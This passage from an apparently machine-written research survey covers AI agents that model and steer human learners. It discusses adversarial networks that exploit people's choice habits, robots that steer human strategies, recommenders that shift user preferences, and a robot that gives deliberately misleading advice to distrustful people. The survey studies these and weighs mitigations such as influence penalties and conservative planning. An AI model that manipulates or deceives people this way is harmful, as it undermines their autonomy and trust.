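| People | 157 new people | 70% |
| People | Network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |

An adversary designed for the wrong kind of learner lost most of its influence. The one designed for people steered them 20 points above chance, about three quarters of the predicted 26.4.

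RaCaS, which did not use a fitted learner model, averaged 69.8% in a separate experiment with the same rules. The adversary's tactics were also similar. It rewarded the target repeatedly at the start, then less often once the person had settled on it, and placed the other option's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other option, so the adversary placed a reward on the other option in the next trial. The adversary learned these tactics by training against the fitted network.

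The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key for a common signal, which made up 90% of 350 trials, and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare signals came, and it fixed their order without using any individual's responses. It put more rare signals towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < .001).

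In the third task, people played an investor for ten rounds. In each round, the investor gets 20 units and sends some to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. One adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as it could. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more. It then returned much less, and nothing in the last round. Another adversary aimed for equal earnings. If someone sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20. Each adversary came closer to its goal than random repayments did, so the same method could produce exploitation or fairness depending on the reward. Both did slightly worse with people than with the fitted network.

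### Why people were harder to steer than the network

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also describe extrapolation error. The adversary pushes people into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, and the network's predictions there may be poor because the training data contain few examples of them.

The way they selected the adversary could make this worse. For the bandit task, they trained 162 versions with different settings and training times, and kept the one that steered the network furthest. That version could have been selected partly because it exploited mistakes in the network, just as the desk robot's planner chose the one layout that its model overrated. But they selected the adversary for Q-learners in the same way, and it lost only 0.4 points against actual Q-learners. Selection therefore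 seems to do little damage when the network describes the learner accurately. The larger loss with people is probably due to errors in the network or differences between the two groups of participants.

Recording how people respond to random interventions gives the network more relevant data. In the investment task, for example, the training data came from people who received random repayments. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With five repayment levels, there are 3,125 possible sequences for the first five rounds, and 232 people can cover at most about 7% of them. A plan that depends on a particular sequence will therefore usually require the network to generalise from similar ones.

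If an adversary fails to produce the predicted behaviour, Dezfouli and colleagues propose adding the new data, retraining the network and designing another adversary. They expect this to succeed in many cases but did not try it. Repeating the process would spread the exploration over many participants, whereas Huang and colleagues' mediator has to explore with the same learners it will later steer.

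### Hidden strategies in repeated encounters

A robot that meets the same person again and again may not need to know what the person believes, as long as it can predict what they will do next time. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, train one network, the encoder $E$, to compress the robot's record of an encounter into a few numbers. Another network, the decoder $D$, uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter:

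$$z_{i+1} = E(\tau_i), \qquad (s', r) \approx D(s, a, z_{i+1})$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the record of encounter $i$. The decoder predicts the robot's next state $s'$ and reward $r$ from its current state $s$ and action $a$. These predictions are accurate only if $z$ captures how the other player will behave, so the networks learn to represent the player's strategy without labels. The robot then learns which actions earn the most reward over many encounters, including actions that lead the other player towards a strategy the robot can handle more easily.

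Xie and colleagues tested the method in air hockey, with one robot arm blocking another's shots. The shooter always aimed away from where the last shot was blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44%, and one that learned the shooter's strategy stopped 91%. The last blocker got a bonus for blocks on the left, and it learned to draw 41% of the shots there. When the blocker didn't plan to influence the shooter, the shots were spread evenly over left, middle and right.

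The influencing robot was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against the other robot's precise shots but failed against people's less exact ones. Xie and colleagues therefore used a version that predicted the next shot without trying to influence it. Against one expert, who also aimed away from the last block, this version blocked 29 of 40 shots and the ordinary method blocked 18.

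This method assumes that every opponent changes strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) allows for different rules by giving the encoder the last several encounters instead of only the last one. When the robot meets someone new, it keeps the movements it has already learned, retrains the encoder and decoder, and picks the movement with the highest predicted reward. In the paper's experiment, a robot pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, some closer than others, and the person built a tower from them. The robot's goal was a tower in a particular order, which it never disclosed.

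Eighteen people each built 35 towers. Over the last five, the new method came closer to the robot's preferred order than an earlier latent-strategy method did (p < .001). This was also true for a building rule the robot had not trained on, although only six people, divided between the two methods, followed it. Parekh and colleagues had told everyone which rule to use, because they expected most people to put the closest block at the bottom. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can identify an assigned rule from a few dozen encounters, but it provides little evidence about people who are free to change how they respond.

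In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) gave people more freedom in a game of tag. Twenty-two people hid at points on a circle, and a robot that had never played before tried to reach them. The robot learned both a person's current strategy and how it was changing, much like the two layers in Sagheb and colleagues' driving planner. It caught people 37% more often than Xie and colleagues' method did. In the last 1,000 rounds, it also led people to hide more often in the half of the circle closer to its starting point.

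But the robot needed 15,000 rounds in total, or about 680 per person. For a second experiment, Parekh and Losey trained it in advance on 10,000 encounters with a simulated person, who either copied the robot's last choice of block, avoided it, or ignored the robot. The robot then tried to pick the same blocks as real people and needed only 30 rounds with each. It matched more blocks than the older method for 10 of 11 people. The exception was someone who used a familiar pattern with the older method and an unfamiliar one with the new.

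Training on simulated people saves time, but it brings back the designer's assumptions about how people learn. Parekh and Losey expect the robot to adapt more slowly to people unlike the simulated ones. Tian and colleagues point out that a robot can't use hidden strategies to teach someone a correct model. The numbers in $z$ help predict behaviour, but the robot can't tell from them whether the person misjudges the arm's speed or its direction.

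### Learning influence from recordings of people

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) recorded pairs of people playing a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players fill pots, plate soup and deliver it. From these recordings, a program estimated the long-term value of each action in each situation, using a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. This approach avoids both simulated people and a separate model of the update rule.

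The program can learn to influence people from recordings that contain no successful influence. In some recordings, a player puts down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and in others, a player picks up a nearby plate and serves the soup. The program can combine the two and learn that leaving a plate beside a partner may get the partner to serve. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had done this deliberately.

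Ten people played with the program under a changed reward, such as double points when the person delivered the soup. It scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players and than one trained by playing with other programs. In a related experiment, a version that inferred the partner's strategy from recent moves learned to block the way to the onions when tomatoes were worth more. It stopped blocking once the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes.

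Hong and colleagues checked that the gains came from influence by pairing the programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The programs all scored about the same with this partner, so the better program's advantage with people probably came from changing what people did. Rewards were also higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of lasting influence because nobody can score until the first soup has cooked.

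These recordings have an advantage over those of people practising alone because each player was responding to someone else's actions. But the other player was a person, and people may respond differently to a robot. The games were also too short to show whether the influence would fade, as it did when drivers repeatedly met the same car.

### How many people a fitted model needs

A network trained on many people may describe none of them well. Tian and colleagues used one average learning rule for all ten participants and named personal rules as a goal for future work. A recurrent network can adapt somewhat to each person because its memory reflects what that person has done so far, which is how Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could exploit a player who kept going back to the target. Early in an interaction, though, the network's predictions depend mostly on the people it was trained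 on.

Parekh and Losey give a bound on how well a trained robot will do with new people from the same population. Let $C$ be its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $N$ the number of different people (or response rules) it trained with. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\text{new}} \le C_{\text{seen}} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\right)}{2N}}$$

$D$ is never negative and measures how far the robot's inferences about people have moved from its starting assumptions. Even if $D$ is zero, training with 22 people adds 0.34 to the guaranteed cost at a 5% error rate, and training with 1,000 people adds 0.06. More rounds with the same people do not increase $N$. The robot may do much better than the bound, as it did in Parekh and Losey's simulations, but a designer with a few dozen participants can't guarantee much about how it will do with the next person.

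### Language models in place of people

Language models could supply many more interactions, since a program can talk to a simulated user thousands of times. Most comparisons between simulated users and real people cover single conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found large differences from real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents they test. An agent that learned to influence such users would probably expect too little resistance from people.

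*SimulatorArena* (2025) found that giving simulators a profile of each user raised the correlation between the simulators' and people's ratings of maths tutors from 0.61 to 0.77. But a simulator could rate a tutor as a pupil would and still learn from the lesson much faster or slower than the pupil does.

Two studies compared how language models and people learn. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models with 110 people in tasks of 100 repeated choices and found that the models shared some human biases but learned differently. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fitted learning rates to data from an experiment in which people and language models repeatedly chose routes. GPT-4o had a higher learning rate than people, so it gave more weight to its latest travel costs. The difference in the ratio of new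 to old weight was larger than the roughly 10% that the analysis treated as negligible.

The result applies only to this task, and models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may differ. But if a simulator learns too fast, a designer who uses it to decide how many demonstrations a person needs may plan too few. That was the more harmful error in Devidze and colleagues' lessons and Huang and colleagues' stag hunt.

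## Planning conservatively when the learner model may be wrong

An agent that has fitted its learner model to data still has to decide how much to rely on it. Conservative planning means choosing actions that stay acceptable if the model is wrong, even though they work less well than bolder actions when it is right. How much less well they work depends on which errors the agent guards against.

### Planning for the worst learner

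The most cautious rule judges every plan by the learner with whom it goes worst. Let $J_f(\psi)$ be the payoff of plan $\psi$ with a learner who follows update rule $f$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of rules the agent considers possible. The agent then chooses

$$\psi^* = \arg\max_{\psi} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_f(\psi)$$

In the example where the agent pays 1 per round to demonstrate a routine and earns 10 if the person adopts it, a fast learner adopts it after three rounds and a slow learner is not worth teaching. The worst-case planner never starts, because every demonstration to a slow learner loses money, so it misses a profit of 7 whenever the person is a fast learner. Being able to check the person's progress after the first round would not change its decision, because that round would still cost 1 with a slow learner.

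A less severe rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is the gap between a plan's payoff and the payoff of the best plan for the same learner.

| Plan | Fast learner | Slow learner | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Three rounds | 7 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| One round, then two more if the person is fast | 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

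Under this rule, the agent should start and then check. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, analyse both rules for a persuader who knows the other person's preferences only approximately.

An agent that plans for the worst case may still act. If adoption were worth 20, the agent would continue for up to sixteen rounds, because even the slow learner would then bring a profit of 4. It would plan for the slow learner, as the most reliable strategy in the stag hunt did. But the result depends heavily on which learners the agent considers possible. If it adds one who never changes, it will refuse to start, however much adoption is worth.

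### Robust persuasion

Economists have studied worst-case planning in detail for persuasion. In their standard model, Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows this rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then acts. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) considers a sender who has a best guess about the receiver's situation but doesn't fully trust it. The sender keeps only the plans with the highest worst-case payoff, then picks the one that does best if the guess is right.

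Their example is a prosecutor who wants long sentences. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 likely, and gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. The prosecutor expects to be the judge's only source of information, but a witness might also testify. The table uses invented prison sentences of 2 to 10 years and counts an acquittal as zero.

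| What the prosecutor reveals | Average sentence with no witness | Average sentence with the most damaging witness |
|---|---|---|
| Calls all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones "guilty" | 7.5 | 0 |
| Reveals exactly what each defendant did | 3 | 3 |
| Reveals only whether each defendant is guilty | 5 | 3 |

The first plan is best if no witness appears, but it leaves the judge only just sure enough to convict. A witness who occasionally identifies a felon makes the judge slightly less sure of guilt in all the other cases, and the judge then acquits almost everyone. Under Dworczak and Pavan's rule, the prosecutor chooses the last plan. If the prosecutor was right that nobody else would testify, this caution lowers the average sentence by a third.

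They also prove a general condition for when the sender must reveal more. Let $V$ be the sender's payoff for each belief the receiver might hold, with ties going against the sender. A robust plan must never leave the receiver unsure between two states $\omega$ and $\omega'$ if, for some probability $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(\lambda \omega + (1-\lambda)\omega') < \lambda V(\omega) + (1-\lambda) V(\omega')$$

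The left side is the payoff when the receiver thinks $\omega$ has probability $\lambda$, and the right side is the average payoff if the receiver learns the truth. A judge acquits when they think guilt is possible but unlikely, so the prosecutor has to separate the innocent from the guilty.

The judge in this theory still reasons perfectly, but the prosecutor doesn't know what else the judge will hear. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026), which builds on the theory, also assumes a standard Bayesian receiver. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, allow for mistakes in the updating itself. Where a perfect reasoner would reach the belief $\nu$, their receiver reaches a distorted belief $D(\nu)$. They mostly assume that the sender knows the distortion, as does *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025). But they also outline a cautious version, in which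 the sender thinks the receiver's belief could fall anywhere close to $\nu$ and plans for the worst of these beliefs.

When the possible errors are small, this kind of caution can reduce the agent's success only slightly. Suppose a prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions and fears that the judge's belief could be off by 0.05. The prosecutor should then aim for a belief of 0.717 instead of 0.667, which lowers the conviction rate from 75% to 70%.

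### Starting from the cautious side

A sender who will meet the same receiver many times can begin with the worst case and then learn. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. A merchant moves only part of the way from the original belief $\mu_0$ to the Bayesian one, and so ends up with

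$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 + \alpha\,\nu$$

The marketplace does not know $\alpha$, which is 1 for a perfect Bayesian and 0 for someone who ignores warnings. Suppose a quarter of orders are fraudulent, and merchants verify an order when they think fraud is at least 60% likely. The marketplace wants them to verify as many orders as possible. It flags every fraudulent order and can also flag some legitimate ones, but each legitimate order it flags makes the warnings less convincing. The table uses the numbers from Pan and colleagues' illustration, where the true $\alpha$ is 0.7.

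| Assumed $\alpha$ | Share of flagged orders that are fraudulent | Share of all orders that merchants verify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (the lowest at which any warning works) | 100% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 30% |
| 0.7 (correct) | 75% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0% |

A marketplace that underestimates how much merchants update has to do a few extra verifications, while one that overestimates it gives warnings that never work. Pan and colleagues' method therefore starts from the lowest value and raises it in equal steps until a warning fails. It then returns to the last value that worked and continues with a new step size, the square of the previous one. The step sizes shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256, and each causes at most one failed warning. Six step sizes are enough for a million rounds. A search that always tested the middle of the remaining range could need 20 tests,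 any of which might fail.

Pan and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, no method can improve on this one's total regret by more than a constant factor. But the proof assumes $\alpha$ never changes. If false alarms gradually made merchants more sceptical, a warning that used to be safe could stop working.

### Limiting how far a plan exploits the model

An agent can also trust its model up to a point that the designer sets. Researchers developed this approach for poker, where a player can win more by exploiting an opponent's habits but may lose heavily if the opponent doesn't have them. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts most. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the resulting strategy, a restricted Nash response,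 is

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \Big[\, p\, u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p) \min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma') \Big]$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ is the model of the opponent and $u$ is the player's expected winnings. At $p = 1$, the player trusts the model completely and plays the best response to it. At $p = 0$, the player ignores the model and plays an equilibrium strategy, which has the best possible worst case. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a paper on such strategies for large games, treats the problem as a single game that begins with a coin toss. Only the opponent sees whether the toss forces them to follow the model.

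Johanson and colleagues built models of seven poker programs, usually from five million hands each. For each model, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose $p$ so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 points a hand from the restricted response. A point is a thousandth of a small bet, and someone who folded every hand would lose 750 a hand. They then played every strategy against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table shows average winnings per hand for four of the models.

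| Program that the strategy was built to beat | Best response: against that program | Best response: against the other seven | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 (very weak) | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 (very weak) | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| PsOpti4 (strong) | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| S1239 (strong) | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |

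The best responses did badly against almost all opponents except the ones they were built to beat. Every best response built for a different program lost to A60, a poor player that the near-equilibrium program beat by 93 points a hand without any model of it.

Limiting exploitation removed most of these losses, but it also cut the winnings from A60 and A80 by almost three quarters. The cost was much smaller for the stronger programs, which have less to exploit. (The restricted response slightly outscored the best response against S1239, which is possible because Johanson and colleagues computed both in a simplified version of poker.)

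The method also tolerates small modelling errors. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75 points a hand, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 and the restricted response to S1239 won 111, apparently because they relied on weaknesses that the two programs share.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss wins more against the model than a restricted response does. In another test, a program played two competition programs that nobody had modelled, choosing among four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. It beat them by more than the near-equilibrium program did when the counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. So a list of models can be useful even if the actual opponent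 is not on it, as long as the agent doesn't exploit any model too far.

In the demonstration example, an agent that gives the fast-learner model a weight of $p$ starts only if $p$ is above 0.3. An agent that averages over its beliefs has the same threshold, but it updates $p$ as it watches the person. In a restricted response, the designer sets $p$ once, whereas Stable Opponent Shaping resets its weight at every step.

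The poker results also come from fixed programs in a game of pure conflict. A pupil who departs from a tutor's model is unlikely to do so in the most harmful way, so a helpful agent that guards against the worst case may give up more than it needs to.

### Losing confidence when predictions fail

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot adjust its trust in the model from moment to moment. Their robot is a small drone that predicts where a person will walk. It assumes that in situation $x$ the person tends to choose actions $u$ with a high value $Q$, such as steps that lead straight to a known destination:

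$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, though researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. When $\beta$ is high, the robot expects the person to walk almost exactly as the model predicts. When $\beta$ is low, the robot predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, so it keeps more distance.

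Suppose a step straight ahead has a value of 0 and a sidestep −1, and the robot considers only $\beta = 10$ (high confidence) and $\beta = 0.05$ (low confidence). A sidestep has a probability of 0.00005 under high confidence and 0.49 under low confidence, so a single sidestep shifts the odds towards low confidence by a factor of about 10,700. A step straight ahead shifts them back by a factor of only 1.95, so the robot needs 14 such steps to recover its earlier confidence. Fisac and colleagues speed up the recovery by gradually discounting old observations.

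They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each walk while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared it with drones whose confidence stayed fixed at one of these two values. When people walked directly to a known destination, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination, the adaptive drone was several seconds faster and just as safe. The drone that was always cautious was therefore no safer than the adaptive one in these tests.

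*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies specialised hardware to make such predictions faster.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, and the people in the recordings could not have reacted to it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to an automated car that influences other drivers. The car infers whether a driver is leading or following in a Stackelberg game, and how well that game describes the driver.

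These inferences control a safety monitor, which takes over from the car's planner when a collision might become unavoidable. A standard monitor guards against every movement the other driver could physically make. The adaptive version ignores movements that are very unlikely under the model. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the model assigns those movements higher probabilities, and the monitor returns to guarding against nearly every physically possible movement.

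Tian and colleagues compared the two monitors in 20 simulated encounters for each kind of driver and road. Neither monitor allowed a collision. The override rate measures how often the monitor took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: full worst case | Roundabout: adaptive | Highway: full worst case | Highway: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
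| Plays it with random errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Two further tests at the roundabout show that the monitor needs both the confidence estimate and the model of influence. Without the confidence estimate, it kept relying on the game when the driver was distracted, and 25% of encounters ended in a collision. With the confidence estimate but no model of influence, it avoided collisions, but its override rate with a driver who played well was 24.7, about the same as under the full worst case. This version did not account for drivers reacting to the car, so it treated those who made room as unpredictable.

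Tian and colleagues also applied both monitors to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive monitor flagged far fewer ordinary manoeuvres as unsafe, though it still flagged some.

The drivers in these tests don't learn from one encounter to the next, but the same principle could help an agent that teaches. In the earlier example, the person responds only to the first demonstration, and the agent keeps giving more because both of its candidate models predict success. The second demonstration doesn't change the person's estimate, which neither model predicted. An agent that then lost confidence in its models and stopped would have lost 2 in total, instead of 1 per round indefinitely.

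This works only if the agent can quickly detect a failed prediction and has a safe action to fall back on. A car can compare its predictions with the other driver's movements many times in two seconds, and it can usually brake. An agent that sees only whether the person adopts the routine can't detect a failed prediction that early.

### Penalising influence

A designer can instead reward the agent for not changing people too much. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply this to a system that chooses content for users. A system that plans ahead to maximise engagement may steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues therefore score each item a user picks in three ways and add up the scores:

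$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u^{\text{rnd}}_t)\Big]$$

The first term measures how engaging the item is under the user's current preferences $u_t$. The second uses the preferences the user started with, $u_0$. The third uses the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" preferences. If the system has changed what the user likes, its recommendations will score well on the first term and badly on the others. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally.

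| Recommender that plans ahead | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra terms | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The users were simulated, so Carroll and colleagues could calculate these scores from the users' true preferences. Without the extra terms, users ended up choosing items they would originally have found slightly unappealing. The extra terms largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement.

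A real designer can't observe preferences and would have to estimate them with a learner model, so errors in that model could also distort the penalty meant to guard against them. Carroll and colleagues tested this by fitting a model to 7,500 recorded sessions, training both recommenders on the model's simulated users, and comparing the model's scores with the true ones. The model estimated a total of 15.15 for the penalised recommender, close to the true total of 15.52. For the unpenalised one, it estimated 7.17, but the true total was 3.36.

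The model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the one that manipulated users, scoring its choices at 1.48 under natural preferences when the true score was −1.83. The order was right because the recommenders' scores were so far apart. An error that large could easily reverse the order of two similar recommenders.

Of the two extra terms, the one for natural preferences depends more on the model. The system can estimate the user's original preferences by interpreting choices the user has already made, but to estimate natural preferences it needs a model of the user's update rule to predict how the user would have changed in circumstances that never occurred. The penalty for each intervention in *More Than Irrational* avoids this problem because the agent only has to count its own actions, but it applies equally to harmful and helpful interventions.

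### A robot that gives misleading advice

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) uses a reward that depends on an observable fact. In its simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites. At each site, the robot scans for threats and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust in the robot. Trust rises when the advice is right and falls when it is wrong, and a mistake counts twice as much as a success.

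The robot needs an assumption about what people do when they don't follow its advice. Under the "disuse" rule, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, so a robot that assumes this has no reason to mislead them. Under the "reverse psychology" rule, they do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose a person's trust is 0.2 and the robot wants them to wear the gear. If it assumes reverse psychology, it should advise *against* the gear, because it then expects the person to put it on 80% of the time. If there is a threat, the bad advice also lowers the person's trust further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite next time.

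Guo and colleagues add a bonus whenever the advice matches what the person finds at the site. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, roughly two thirds of what is at stake in the choice of gear, and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site. The table shows the results when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot's sensors are accurate. Mission scores combine injuries and lost time, so scores closer to zero are better.

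| Robot assumes that a distrustful person | Such a person actually | Score without bonus | Final trust | Score with bonus | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Does the opposite | Uses own judgement | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |
| Uses own judgement | Does the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |

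If the robot assumes reverse psychology when people actually use their own judgement, it loses 98 points, and the bonus recovers 46 of them. When the assumption is right, the bonus takes away 65 points. With people who started out with high trust, at 0.67, the bonus took away almost nothing.

The bonus does not depend on the assumed response rule, because the robot earns it only for advice that turns out to be correct. But the robot still uses that rule to decide whether the bonus is worth pursuing. At the last site, where the bonus is tiny, giving misleading advice to a distrustful person remains the robot's best choice. Final trust rises only to 0.35, versus 0.48 for the robot that never has a reason to mislead, so the bonus evidently did not make the advice honest in every run.

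### The help that caution withholds

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they make agents less useful. The worst-case planner loses 7 with every fast learner, and the penalised recommender loses 30% of its engagement. Penalties on influence are especially hard to justify for a tutor or a therapist. A tutor would be penalised when a pupil comes to enjoy algebra, because the pupil's preferences have moved away from both their original ones and those they would have developed with random exercises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no designer can list every acceptable one.

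These methods also tend to treat doing nothing as safe. A physiotherapy patient who gets no encouragement may give up, partly because of the agent's inaction. If the designer leaves this harm out of the agent's payoff, a worst-case planner will choose inaction even when it is the worst option for the patient.

An agent's caution does not have a consistent effect on the person it is trying to influence. The plan that is best for the prosecutor when there is no witness leads the judge to convict half of the innocent defendants, while the robust plan leads the judge to convict none. More generally, Dworczak and Pavan prove that there is always a robust plan that is either at least as informative as the standard one or can't be ranked against it by informativeness. By contrast, *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) studies a sender who doesn't know what the receiver believed at the start.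 This sender hedges by recommending approval in more situations but less often in each, and when the sender knows less about the receiver's beliefs, both can end up worse off.

Much of the loss from planning conservatively comes from guarding against learners who are very unlikely to exist. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) reduces this loss by considering only starting beliefs that fit the receiver's past behaviour. The adaptive monitor does something similar by ignoring improbable movements. Both methods reduce the loss most when the person's past behaviour is a good guide to how they will react to the agent. An agent planning a new kind of intervention can't assume that it is.

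The objection is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse. A desk robot can try a new layout for one day, ask the person about it and put the old one back, so refusing to try would prevent little harm. The objection is weaker for a recommender that gradually changes what people want. Such a system may get no sign of a mistake, because users whose preferences have shifted still click on what it shows them. A limit on influence that the designer sets in advance makes more sense there, even though it will block some changes that users would have welcomed.
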